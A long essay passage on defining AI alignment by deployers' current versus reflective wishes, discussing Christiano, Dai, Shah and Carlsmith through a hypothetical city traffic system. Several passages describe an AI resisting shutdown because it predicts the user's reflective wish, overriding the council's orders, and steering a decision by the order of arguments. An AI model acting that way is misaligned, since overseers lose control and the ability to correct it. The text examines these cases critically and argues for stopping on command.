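David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005, when he asked why anyone should improve people's wishes before acting on them. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check that my watch has a good battery, because the time is independent of my watch and a faulty watch may get it wrong. But if the time were whatever my watch displayed, the watch could not be wrong, and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch thinks many philosophers are in this second position about value, because they hold that a person's responses make things good for her, yet insist on correcting those responses first. He asks what the correction is for if there is nothing independent for the responses to get right.

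Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the correction, though he had earlier argued against full-information theories. His reason is that a theory based on people's attitudes should use their attitudes to the options as they really are, and someone who is misinformed is responding to something else. One of his examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She longs for a happy marriage to this man, which is not available. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, repeating the complaint that these theories privilege some of our actual responses over others.

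The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason for idealising in *On the limits of idealized values*. He wants a theory to allow for people being wrong about what they value. He imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot with no consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. A theory that took Alfred's present wish as final could not count it as a mistake.

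The strength of Enoch's objection depends on whether a deployer wishes for something as a means or as an end. The head of transport wants the fences in order to make the city safer without ruining it. Whether they will do so doesn't depend on her wishes, just as the time doesn't, so correcting her about it needs no special defence. Her final weighing of lives against open streets is harder, because there may be no independent fact for longer thought to discover. One can still say that she *wants* to decide such things carefully, and that an AI which predicts her careful decision is doing as she asks. This justifies only as much reflection as she would want, which may be a good deal less than full information. It also doesn't assume that her considered wish is good, which a definition of what she intended doesn't require.

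### Christiano's preferences-on-reflection

In the 2019 discussion where Wei Dai raised his concerns, Christiano distinguished "preferences-as-elicited", which are what people say or show they want when asked now, from "preferences-on-reflection", which are what they would want after an idealised process of thought. He called this the most important distinction to get clear in the discussion. He explained that by "preference" alone he usually means preference on idealised reflection, or whatever "actual preference" ought to mean, though he acknowledged that nobody has a real definition of it to check against.

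He gave a practical reason for this usage. People want AI systems to keep them informed and in control, but someone working with a very capable system may be unable to tell whether they are in control. Suppose the traffic system asks the head of transport to approve every change, but chooses which options she sees and how it describes them. If asked, she would say she is in charge. But if she wants to actually be in charge, her answer does not settle whether she is, and the system must consider what she would say if she understood the arrangement.

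Christiano then qualified his term. He defined his actual preferences as those for which he would rather have an AI that satisfies them than any other kind of AI. He offered only as a hypothesis that what he would say after a particular process of reflection captures these preferences. The hypothesis would fail if reflection made him selfish, with values opposed to his current ones. Any given process might fail in some other way, and perhaps none would succeed. He still considered reflection the best mechanism anyone can hope for, because any better idea for finding out what people want could become part of the process. That argument shows that nothing outside reflection can beat it, but not that the best version is good enough to act on. It also leaves open whether the same person would reach different answers by considering the same questions in a different order.

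Part of the confusion in the discussion came from Christiano's full phrase, "short-term preferences-on-reflection", since short-term preferences sound like the unreflective kind. Issa Rice, another participant, listed six senses in which a preference could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant:

| Sense | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About the near future | About the distant future | Short |
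| What the AI evaluates | Its next action | Progress towards an open-ended goal | Short |
| Amount of reflection | What the person wants now | What the person would want after much more thought | Long |
| Search for options | A limited search that misses surprising plans | A search that finds them | A separate matter, about how good the AI is at optimising |
| *De dicto* or *de re* | *De dicto* | *De re* | A separate matter, about two senses in which an AI can serve the preferences |
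| The person's grasp of the AI's reasons | Can understand them without AI help | Has some procedure for evaluating them with AI help | Neither |

Christiano thus accepted "short" for the first two senses and "long" for the third, but he did not think the words fit the other senses. On the sixth, he said that some people hope humans with AI help could reveal preferences-on-reflection, but that he does not define them that way. Rice had also asked whether the person does the reflecting or the AI predicts it, and guessed that Christiano meant prediction.

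Another participant objected to the first answer. If an AI serves only preferences about the near future, it might conclude that people want sweets and junk food, since on reflection they like the taste and avoid it only because of what happens later. Christiano replied that he meant what people want to happen soon, ranked partly by its effects further ahead, such as preferences for control, knowledge and resources. This made the first sense practically the same as the second. An AI that served the head of transport in this way would work out what she would want it to do next if she had thought hard about where that leads, rather than redesign the city for 2126 based on its own forecast of her tastes.

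Christiano's later account changes how one should read his 2018 definition of intent alignment. By that account, a wish can concern a particular moment even if H would hold it only after reflection, so his 2018 remark about what H wants at a particular moment need not refer to current wishes, as it seemed to. He gave this account a year later and was describing his general usage, so applying it to the 2018 text takes some inference, but doing so is the most natural way to read the two together.

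If intent means what H would want after reflection, two of the four assistants that went shopping for H are trying to do the right thing, because they aim at what H would want if told of the allergy. This is true even though one of them is mistaken about the allergy and buys oranges. An assistant that knew of the allergy but bought oranges anyway, because H had asked for them without having been told of it, would be serving H's current wish but would not be intent-aligned. The participants in 2019 still disagreed about what follows when a person tries to shut an AI down and the AI predicts that the person would not want to on reflection.

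## Whether reflection leads to one answer

The examples so far have assumed that the head of transport has one considered wish, which an AI can predict well or badly. She may not. If different ways of reflecting would lead her to different conclusions, and none of them has a better claim to be hers, then the AI has nothing definite to predict. As an argument against the reflective reading, this runs:

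1. Different reasonable idealisation procedures lead the same person to different wishes.
2. Nothing about the person picks out one procedure as the right one until somebody makes a further choice.
3. So there is often no fact about what the deployers would want after reflection.

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had leaned towards the view he criticises, that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. A definition of "intended" can rest on a weaker claim than that, but it still requires that considered wishes exist.

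### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose the head of transport has learned every relevant fact and must still choose between the fences and the slower plan with more crossings, which would keep the streets open but prevent six fewer deaths a year. The facts don't settle whether open streets are worth six more deaths a year. Before deciding, she hears two arguments, neither of which contains a false statement or a logical error.

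One argument is that a public body should not trade lives for convenience, and that the six people who would die each year never agreed to die so that others could cross where they like. The other is that people accept risks like this in ordinary life. In a city of 600,000, six deaths a year is a risk of one in 100,000 for each resident. Residents still went out and led their lives when thirty people died each year and the risk was five times as high.

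If she hears the argument about lives first, she adopts its principle. The argument about risk then sounds like an excuse, since people may accept risks for themselves but the council would be imposing this one. If she hears the argument about risk first, she comes to think that a good city balances safety against everything else. The argument about lives then seems too strong, because it would also require the council to close every road.

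A simple model explains the difference. Her view is a score that starts at zero, and is positive when she favours the fences and negative when she favours open streets. An argument moves her score two points towards the side it supports, or one point if it opposes a view she already holds, and hearing it again does not change the score.

| Order | After one argument | After both | What she wants |
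|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, then risk | +2 | +1 | Fences |
| Risk, then lives | −2 | −1 | Open streets |

Both end points are stable because she has no more arguments to hear. If each argument moved her two points regardless of what she already thought, she would finish at zero in either order. So the order matters here only because accepting one argument makes her less receptive to the other. That isn't obviously a fault in her reasoning, since someone with good grounds for a principle should require a stronger argument against it.

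This is called path dependence, meaning that the outcome of reflection depends on the order and manner in which the person reflects. An AI that presents the arguments can exploit this. The traffic system could get the fences approved just by starting with the argument about lives, without telling her anything false. It would have the same power as whoever sets the order of votes for the three councillors who disagree about humps, cameras and signals.

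Telling her about the effect might help. She might look for a third consideration that settled the matter from either starting point. If she found one, her reflection would converge. She might also conclude that the two arguments are evenly matched, which would be a third end point.

### How often reasonable procedures disagree

Nobody has completed an idealised reflection, so how far real people would diverge after one is an open empirical question. The procedures are least likely to disagree about mistakes of fact. For example, Brandt's, Railton's, Lewis's and Yudkowsky's procedures would all correct the head of transport's ignorance about the shops and the older residents.

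The claim is stronger when a person's final values conflict or could change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and it is unclear whether her idealised reflection should include reading it. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. Requiring full information seems to favour reading it, but would also expose her to any other text that could change her values. Carlsmith also doubts that information can resolve conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. If we cannot work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we know today, we could not do so by knowing all the facts.

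Research on ordinary preferences partly supports both sides. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats preferences in new situations as mostly formed through reflection rather than already present. It also cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. That is mildly encouraging for the view that reflection leads to one answer, but both of the head of transport's end points are stable too. A test of convergence would have to take similar people through the same material by different routes and compare their conclusions.

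*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's moral preferences shift over time, which preference an AI should follow depends on why they shifted. On this view, alignment should take account of "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from more deliberation, and might ignore "illegitimate" ones. If the person's preferences have not yet formed properly, the paper recommends presenting more scenarios until they have. That is sensible advice if the preferences will settle in the same place whichever scenarios the person sees. But where the head of transport's preferences settle might depend on which scenario she sees next, and deciding which of her changes were legitimate would still require a standard.

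### What could pick out one procedure

An obvious candidate for this standard is full information, since an adviser who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. Carlsmith imagines such an adviser as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. The adviser's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and the best explanation he can offer is that it is kind of like happiness. The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. The thought experiment assumes that he would agree with the adviser if he went through the process that produced the adviser, but he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed. It is hard to see what fact about the present Carlsmith makes only the first process count as his own reflection.

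Most reflection procedures require personal qualities, such as vivid imagination, empathy and calm, as well as information. Choosing these qualities is a value judgement. The head of transport might give the child's death less weight when calm than when upset, and no fact about roads establishes that her calm judgement is better.

Another idea is to use whichever procedure she would choose after reflecting. That is circular, because we would first need a procedure for that reflection. Requiring that a procedure lead her to endorse it is not enough either. Both orders of the two arguments could pass this test, because each leaves her thinking that she heard the important point first. Carlsmith observes that brainwashing could also pass.

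The premise that somebody has to choose a procedure therefore looks right, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. People disagree about exactly how little hair makes someone bald, yet some people are plainly bald, and Carlsmith grants that considered wishes may be like this. Where the reasonable procedures agree, there can be a fact about what a deployer would want, even if nothing favours one procedure over the rest. The argument succeeds only for questions on which the procedures disagree.

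Carlsmith responds by treating his hypothetical selves as advisers whom he may trust more or less. He thinks a person at some point has to decide what to value and cannot simply discover it. The head of transport therefore still has a choice to make after both arguments, and an AI that picks one of her end points and acts on it makes that choice for her.

### Acting without a single answer

A cautious AI could act only on what nearly all reflection procedures agree on. Suppose the traffic system simulates ten reasonable ways for the head of transport to reflect. All ten would keep the crossing outside the hospital, which the original plan closes, but six favour open streets and four favour the fences. The system would keep the crossing and hand the rest of the decision back to her. It should be wary of acting on the six-to-four majority, because the count depends on how somebody divided up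 the procedures. If one of the four that favour fences were split into five slightly different versions, fences would lead eight to six. Near-unanimity is more robust, but it may cover little that anyone was seriously considering. For example, Carlsmith says his possible selves would mostly agree that he should not devote himself to eating bricks.

Alternatively, the person's current views about how to reflect could determine the procedure. The system would ask the head of transport how she wants to make up her mind. She might answer that she wants to hear a bereaved parent and a shopkeeper on the same day, and then wait a week. If she would want the fences after that, then fences are her considered wish, even if another procedure would have led her to a different answer.

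Carlsmith has three objections to this method. First, she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the fences. Second, it is unclear why her views about procedure should overrule her other wishes. Third, the method treats those views as infallible, so someone who prefers to stop listening early would be right to do so by definition. The last two objections matter less for a definition of "intended" than for a theory of value, because the definition only has to identify her own way of reflecting, even if it is a bad one. The drawback is that if a deployer wants no further reflection, her current wishes count as what she intended.

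A more permissive approach accepts a range of outcomes. Rosati (1995) notes that full-information theories already allow for ties, but in a tie a single adviser is indifferent between the options. The head of transport's two end points are a worse problem, because at each she would firmly reject what she would want at the other.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers one way to put limits on the range. It writes D(τ; θ) for a person's dissatisfaction with a course of events τ, judged from her final state of preference θ. Dissatisfaction is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The paper also sets a tolerance, ε, for how much of this regret is admissible. With invented scores out of ten, the head of transport's options might look like this:

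| Plan | Dissatisfaction if she heard about lives first | Dissatisfaction if she heard about risk first |
|---|---|---|
| Fences | 1 | 8 |
| Slower traffic and more crossings | 7 | 1 |
| Fences on the two deadliest roads, crossings elsewhere | 4 | 3 |
| No change | 10 | 9 |

With a tolerance of 4, an AI should choose the mixed plan, the only one that both versions of her could accept. With a tolerance of 2, no plan is acceptable to both. If the system considered only the final state she actually reaches, it could satisfy the measure by putting up the fences and making sure she heard about lives first. A range of acceptable outcomes therefore has to cover the final states she could have reached without the system's steering.

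Carlsmith returned to the problem in a later essay on AIs that do "human-like philosophy", his term for extending human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend them, and that different people might do so differently even after reflection. He thinks an AI can be safe without getting this exactly right, because killing people and lying about one's motives are easy to recognise as unwanted, many borderline cases have low stakes, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. His main exception is manipulation. An AI much more capable than its deployers would need a good grasp of which kinds of influence they would accept, from mild ones such as choosing the order of two honest arguments to ones they could not understand.

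### Deployers who want different things

If the decision goes back to the full council, reflection may lead its members to disagree. Suppose all seven councillors would vote for the fences tonight, but after a full account of the next ten years, four would want open streets and three would still want the fences. Defining the council's intention by its wishes after reflection would then replace one clear wish with a split, without providing a rule for handling it. The council could apply its usual majority rule, but someone would still have to decide whether that rule should govern hypothetical votes.

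Reflection can also lead people to agree. If four councillors oppose a bus lane because they think it will delay ambulances, and three support it because they think it will speed them up, a trial could settle the question and bring all seven into agreement. In this case, someone following the councillors' current wishes would have to choose a side, while someone following their wishes after reflection would not. The result can also depend on whether the councillors reflect alone or together. In a debate about the fences, a persuasive colleague might win over two of the four who would have chosen open streets on their own, changing the vote from four to three against the fences to five to two in favour.

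In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish "direct alignment", with the goals of an AI system's operator, from "social alignment", which takes into account everyone the system affects. They consider ideal social alignment unattainable in practice and propose working from a partial ordering of society's preferences, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The operator can be an organisation such as a council, which faces a smaller version of the social problem among its own members. Both now and after reflection, all seven members might prefer fences with a hospital crossing to fences without one, but have no shared ranking of fences and open streets. Their shared preferences would then establish that any fences should include the crossing, but not whether to build fences.

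*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target. It proposes a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and lets other trade-offs vary locally. The paper presents this floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. This implies that reflection converges, at least on these points, and plenty of people would probably accept that for honesty. But the floor is supposed to be non-negotiable, so it would bind even deployers who reflected and rejected it. In those cases, its authority would have to come from something other than the deployers' wishes.

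A single person can be divided in much the same way as a council. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) presents a simplified model in which a person or group consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the system wants" could then mean the mechanism's output, what the individual parts want, or the result of some better mechanism.

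Each choice can go wrong. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to help you be more productive at work. If it serves only the request your mechanism produced, it might make you care less about your friends and family, since they compete with work for your attention. If it serves your parts instead, and confidently applies the reflective reading, it might respond to a request for a holiday with your partner by simulating years of your inner deliberation, deciding that you really want to break up, and booking somewhere horrible to start the argument. Kulveit and Hadshar do not think consulting people's preferences about their preferences solves the problem, because there may be many stable combinations of the two, possibly infinitely many.

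Kulveit and Hadshar apply the same analysis to a real deployer, Microsoft. In 2023 its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his marriage. Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that part of Microsoft probably craved the attention, another part worried about bad publicity, and a third cared only about value for shareholders. They argue that almost any behaviour can count as aligned if nobody has specified how an AI should treat a deployer whose own wishes conflict, though they don't claim that Sydney was aligned.

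One natural way to combine the preferences of several parties is to choose a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, in that party's own judgment, without being worse for another. Critch proved that when parties with different beliefs share a machine, such a policy must tend over time to favour whichever party better predicts what the machine observes. This happens because each party will give up influence in situations it considers unlikely in exchange for influence in those it expects.

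Suppose councillors A and B start with equal weight. Each month A gives an 80% chance that traffic will fall, and B gives 50%. Each month that traffic falls, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After five such months the ratio is about 10.5 to 1, and A has 91% of the weight. B's wishes now count for little because B was worse at forecasting traffic, which has no bearing on whether B was right to care about open streets. Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution but "somewhat cruel". A council might accept the bargain on a question of traffic flow but find it alarming on a question of what the city is for.

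### When "misaligned" has no answer

If deployers could reach several end points by reasonable reflection, there are at least three ways to complete the reflective definition of alignment:

- An AI is aligned only if its action is acceptable at every end point, and otherwise it is misaligned.
- An AI is aligned if its action is acceptable at one end point or more.
- An AI is aligned if its action is acceptable at every end point and misaligned if it is acceptable at none, and in the remaining cases the question has no answer.

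The head of transport has four options, and the tolerance is 2. If an action must be acceptable at every end point of her reflection, any AI the council could deploy is misaligned, even one that changes nothing. Calling them all misaligned would blame the AI for a division in the deployer, although one respondent to Bensinger's survey did count incoherent preferences as a failure. If an action only has to be acceptable at one end point, an AI that builds the fences and an AI that opens the streets are both aligned, even though they do opposite things and at each end point she would strongly regret one of them.

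Allowing for cases with no answer fits ordinary usage better, since we would hesitate to say that either of these AIs had defied her. But it oddly counts the mixed plan as misaligned, because its scores of 4 and 3 are acceptable at neither end point, while the other two plans, each of which one version of her would hate, are not counted as misaligned. Raising the tolerance to 4 makes the mixed plan the only aligned one, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance, which reflection does not determine.

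The current reading also has gaps, such as the council's contradictory demands about Mill Road and the three councillors' circular rankings. Deployers can often close these gaps by saying which wish comes first. The head of transport can likewise choose between her two end points, as long as the system shows her both and waits for her decision before doing anything she cannot undo.

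## Which reading should define alignment

An AI can serve what its deployers want now, what they would want after reflection, both, or neither. The traffic system illustrates all four cases, provided the council's wishes after reflection are definite enough to compare with its current ones.

| Case | Does it serve what the council wants now? | Does it serve what the council would want after reflection? | Example |
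|---|---|---|---|
| Both served | Yes | Yes | The system retimes the signals near the hospital, and ambulances arrive a minute sooner at no cost to anyone |
| Obeyed but regretted | Yes | No | The system puts up the fences that the council approved |
| Overruled but endorsed | No | Yes | The system refuses to put up the fences and builds crossings against the council's orders |
| Neither served | No | No | The system confuses two junctions in the accident records and retimes the wrong signals, and six more people die |

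"Endorsed" here means only that the council would approve of the crossings after reflection. On the night, it would be furious.

The hospital signals count as a success under nearly all the main proposed definitions of alignment. The definitions differ on the other three cases, and therefore on which of those cases alignment researchers should try to prevent.

### Separating motives from competence

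In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and several researchers debated the definition soon afterwards. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, supported it because it offered a new way to divide the work. Researchers had usually tried to define the behaviour they wanted from an AI and then find a way to get it. Shah preferred to separate motivation (getting the AI to try to do what people want) from competence (making it good enough to succeed).

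He thought this placed the urgent difficulty in the AI's motivation. An AI with good motives will still make mistakes, but he thought those were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He worried more about small errors in a definition of good behaviour because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. A powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong definition could therefore do enormous damage, whereas slightly imperfect motives might do little. He also pointed out that people can already have the right motivation. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for all his goals. He conceded that the approach was informal and that few people had worked on it.

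On this approach, nobody has to work out the operator's considered wishes in advance. Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. A traffic system of this kind might fence one road for three months, count how many pedestrians stopped coming, and report back to the council. If all systems behaved like this, they would probably rarely follow instructions that their operators later regretted, and the consequences would probably be small when they did.

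Because the definition depends on the system's motives, the table alone doesn't show which cases are alignment failures. The system that confuses two junctions serves neither kind of wish, but it is aligned because it is trying to help. Whether the two middle cases are failures depends on what "wants" means. If it means the council's current wishes, the fences are not an alignment failure, but the crossings are, because the system knowingly defies the council. If it means considered wishes, as it usually does for Christiano, the system that builds the crossings is aligned. The fences are then an honest mistake if the system didn't foresee that the council would come to reject them, and an alignment failure if it foresaw this and went ahead.

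Shah's position is closer to the current-wishes reading. He described his subject as getting AIs to do what we want, as distinct from making the future go well. He also doubted that AI designers should try to correct problems that operators don't want corrected.

### Harm from a well-motivated AI

Dai found the division useful but disagreed that the urgent problems all fall under motivation. He was particularly worried that a sincere AI could corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer them pleasures as hard to resist as an addictive video game. While working out how to improve the world for people, it could also come up with arguments that are extremely persuasive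 but wrong.

The traffic system could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it looks for the plan that councillors will like best by testing thousands of versions on a model of their reactions. The winning plan may be excellent, or it may be mediocre but exploit a weakness in how councillors judge plans. The more versions the system tries, the more likely it is to find such a weakness. The council would then approve a plan it would later regret.

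Dai also questioned the advice to avoid irreversible actions, because deciding what counts as irreversible already requires values. Nobody can undo all the consequences of an action, so people call it reversible if they can undo the ones that matter to them. His example was someone who thinks that reducing suffering matters above everything else, and who might therefore want to devote all their resources to preventing space colonisation. For that person, using them for anything else is an irreversible loss. In the fence example, the council can take the fences down in year ten, and new shops may open. A councillor who cares about having shops would therefore call the decision reversible, but one who cares about the families who ran the old shops would not.

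Shah replied that an AI would only need to predict which actions a person would find crazy and get approval before taking them, which would not require a perfect understanding of "irreversible". Most employees have a similar sense of what they can do on their own and what they should check with a manager. He added that he meant something like keeping to the status quo, which is easier to recognise than reversibility.

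This helps with bizarre plans, but the approver can also be unreliable. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI that has confused goals and many security holes, and has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI could not safely ask such a person about every action it was considering. It would have to break each decision into questions the person could handle, and combine the answers correctly. Doing this badly could corrupt the person or lead the AI to the wrong conclusion. Dai regarded this as a hard problem of competence. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AI systems do, so that cautious people would have time to deliberate before approving anything with a large impact.

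The fences would probably get through all of these safeguards, because they look like ordinary road engineering, the council read and approved the plan, and workers can remove them in a week. The council had no reason to think harder about the plan, and requiring the AI to ask permission doesn't give the council one.

Shah thought the outcome would depend largely on the operators. If they agree that working out what to value is hard and important, an AI that is trying to help them will help with that too. If they don't, he was very pessimistic about getting an AI to do it anyway. He therefore treated this as a problem of persuading and coordinating people. Dai answered that coordination usually fails, and that it should be easier to convince a small number of AI designers than everybody who will use their systems. That may well be true, but designers would then be building in a concern for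 reflection that many users never asked for.

Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem, but thought it needed its own name, since technology, competition and death would all change people's values even without AI. As a partial remedy, he suggested that people could reflect at their own pace, sheltered from events, and take control of their resources when they were ready. He worked on motives instead because of a rough estimate. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 years of "subjective" time, and guessed that, if it did, alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. That is an expected loss of nearly 7%, or about 0.3% a year. He thought the same amount of work on influencing how values change would do perhaps a tenth as much good.

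Dai thought value corruption was as large a risk as badly motivated AI, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. Neither claimed to have a calculation that should convince the other. They were closer on how many people should work on each risk. Dai estimated that about 20 people were then working full-time on motivation and nobody on value corruption. He argued that even someone who thought the second risk was ten times smaller should want two people working on it. Christiano said a ratio of about ten to one sounded right.

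### Wishes that only reflection can interpret

The case for the reflective reading is strongest when the deployers cannot check whether a wish has been fulfilled, as with Christiano's examples of being in control and well informed. In 2019 Dai raised the related problem that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's real goals and plans for them, and may lose ground to AIs that serve nobody. Christiano answered that he meant wishes like making money and keeping the user in control of the company and its profits, or gaining flexible influence that the user could later turn to any purpose, rather than wishes like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable".

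Suppose the council asks its system to manage twenty years of transport contracts and to keep the council in charge throughout. One contract gives the supplier ownership of all the traffic data, which would make it nearly impossible to change supplier in year eight. No councillor notices the clause, and if asked, they would all say the contract was fine. A system that relied on their opinion would fail to keep the council in charge, even though the council had asked it to.

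This argument shows that some current wishes can only be interpreted by reflection, because they are about facts the deployers can't see. It doesn't follow that an AI should replace a wish the deployers fully understand with one they would form after a year of moral argument.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference website Arbital, makes a more general argument. It imagines the Ancient Greeks having to choose the goals of an advanced AI and asks how they could have avoided dooming later generations. Many Greeks accepted slavery, and an AI that served their current wishes might have preserved it indefinitely. People today could make the same mistake by giving an AI their current definition of "liberal democratic values". They can predict that further discussion would lead them to revise it a little, so they have a reason not to want to be stuck with it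 a million years from now.

On the reflective reading, the fences are a failure and the crossings are a success. The system that retimes the wrong signals also fails if judged by its actions, but is only mistaken if judged by its motives. In the 2019 discussion, Issa Rice pointed out that an AI that acts on people's considered wishes will often make them unhappy, because the point of reflection is that people come to disagree with their earlier selves.

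The argument about the Greeks is strongest if nobody can change the AI's goals later. If the Greeks could have corrected their AI whenever they changed their minds, they could have reflected at their own pace. So it matters whether an AI that serves considered wishes would let people correct it.

### An AI that expects its user to change her mind

An AI is corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts by the people in charge of it to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 MIRI paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, introduced the idea. In the paper, a corrigible AI must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

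Dai thought the reflective reading conflicted with the purpose of the original idea, which was that someone could always press the shutdown button and the AI would stop. If an AI believed, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection he would want it to keep running, it would resist his physical attempt to shut it down.

Christiano replied that being corrigible differs from satisfying someone's considered wishes. An AI serving those wishes would be corrigible only if the person would want that on reflection, and they might not. Even so, he thought it might be wise to enforce corrigibility in every case, "for robustness reasons". He also expected that a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people would be right on average if it ever decided not to defer.

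An example with invented numbers shows why being right most of the time may not be enough. Suppose the head of transport presses the stop button, and the system is 95% sure that she would want it to keep running if she had time to think. Suppose also that it would be right in 95 out of 100 such cases. Each unnecessary stop causes a day of bad traffic, and each wrongful refusal to stop does as much harm as fifty such days. Over the hundred cases, always stopping does as much harm as 95 days of bad traffic, and never stopping does as much as 250. Refusing would be the better policy only if a wrongful refusal did less than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

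In this example, the system should behave the same way under both readings. The head of transport would want a system that stops when she tells it to, even though she would usually come to think the stop was unnecessary. A system that predicted her considered wishes well would therefore stop.

A system that misunderstood her would be more dangerous. It might be 99.9% confident and wrong, and it would then refuse to stop unless wrongly refusing were more than 999 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. Such errors are also likely to be concentrated in the cases that matter, because people tend to try to stop a system when it has misunderstood something. An enforced rule of stopping on command protects against these errors because it does not depend on the system's estimate.

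On the reflective reading, the rule has a drawback. The head of transport will sometimes shut the system down when she would have preferred, on reflection, to leave it on, and the system will obey. Someone who accepts this is tolerating some regretted shutdowns to lower the risk that the system serves neither her current wishes nor her considered ones. It is consistent to define alignment by considered wishes and still build AI systems that obey current ones when people want to turn them off.

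### Good outcomes as the standard

A much broader definition is based on whether an AI's results are good. In *AI alignment*, another Arbital article, Yudkowsky (2015) defines the field as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He uses "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea that people are still debating. He compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, and rejects the idea that safety is a separate subject from building the machine. He says engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of how to build bridges that stay up.

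Arbital's *Total alignment* describes the most demanding version of alignment, in which an AI could work out the exact value of any well-described outcome. "Value" here means whatever we really do value or really should. Such an AI would not need crude instructions such as "keep your impact low", because it could identify the bad impacts of any plan, even a very strange one that no person had considered.

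By this standard, the fences and the mistake at the two junctions are failures if they make the city worse, and the crossings are a success if the council's considered wish is also the right one. An AI can also fail this standard while serving both kinds of wish. If the mayor would still want to rig the election after reflection, a system that helped would succeed on either reading of "what the deployers intended" but fail by the Arbital standard, assuming that nobody should value a rigged election.

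Christiano thought the definition covered too much. Better predictions lead to better outcomes, so an AI that learned to forecast the weather more accurately would count as more aligned, and alignment would no longer be distinct from capability. The definition also includes problems that people would face even if nobody built AI. Dai was content to include problems that AI makes much worse, or that better AI design might help to solve. He considered doing what a person wants a moderate degree of alignment, and working out and satisfying their true values a higher degree.

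Part of the disagreement turned out to be about words. Christiano explained that he used "want" for a hard-to-define idealisation, so adding "truly" changed nothing for him. Dai said this had been a big part of the difference he saw between their views. They discussed calling the broad subject "beneficial AI" and keeping "AI alignment" for Christiano's narrower problem. Dai thought this was the best solution on the merits of the terms alone, provided everyone could agree to switch.

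Christiano recalled that he had been happily using the term "AI control" until 2017, when Bensinger, who later wrote the survey question, suggested "AI alignment" and proposed a definition that seemed fine to Christiano. They later settled on something like making the AI try to do the right thing, or coping with the results if it tries to do the wrong thing. Bensinger's survey question falls between the definitions, since it covers results, as Arbital's does, but judges them by what the deployers intended.

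### Safety without an AI that shares our considered values

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, proposes a standard that relies much less on anyone's values. He defines the alignment problem as how to get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task, without a "loss of control". He says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it is meant to run on. A loss of control happens when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. To solve the problem, people must avoid a loss of control, gain access to the benefits, build superintelligent AI agents, and be able to use those agents' main useful abilities safely.

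Carlsmith calls the stricter goal of building an AI that fully shares the values we would endorse in the limit of reflection "complete alignment". He traces the belief that it is necessary to an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Nobody can contain a superintelligent AI's pursuit of its long-term goals, whether by restricting its options or by giving it rules such as "don't lie".
2. Nobody will be able to correct it or shut it down either.
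3. Unless its goals are exactly right, pursuing them without limit will produce a future with almost no value.

He doesn't take any of these steps for granted. He thinks that restrictions and rules may well help and that people should not give up on being able to correct such systems. He also finds the extreme version of the third step quite counterintuitive.

His earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, compares AI with everyday life. Someone who wants to rescue Bob's grandmother from a fire, and wonders whether killing her in the process would be all right, need only consider what the actual Bob would say, not what he would think with a brain the size of a galaxy. People mostly behave well by following common norms and avoiding what would obviously appal the person in front of them.

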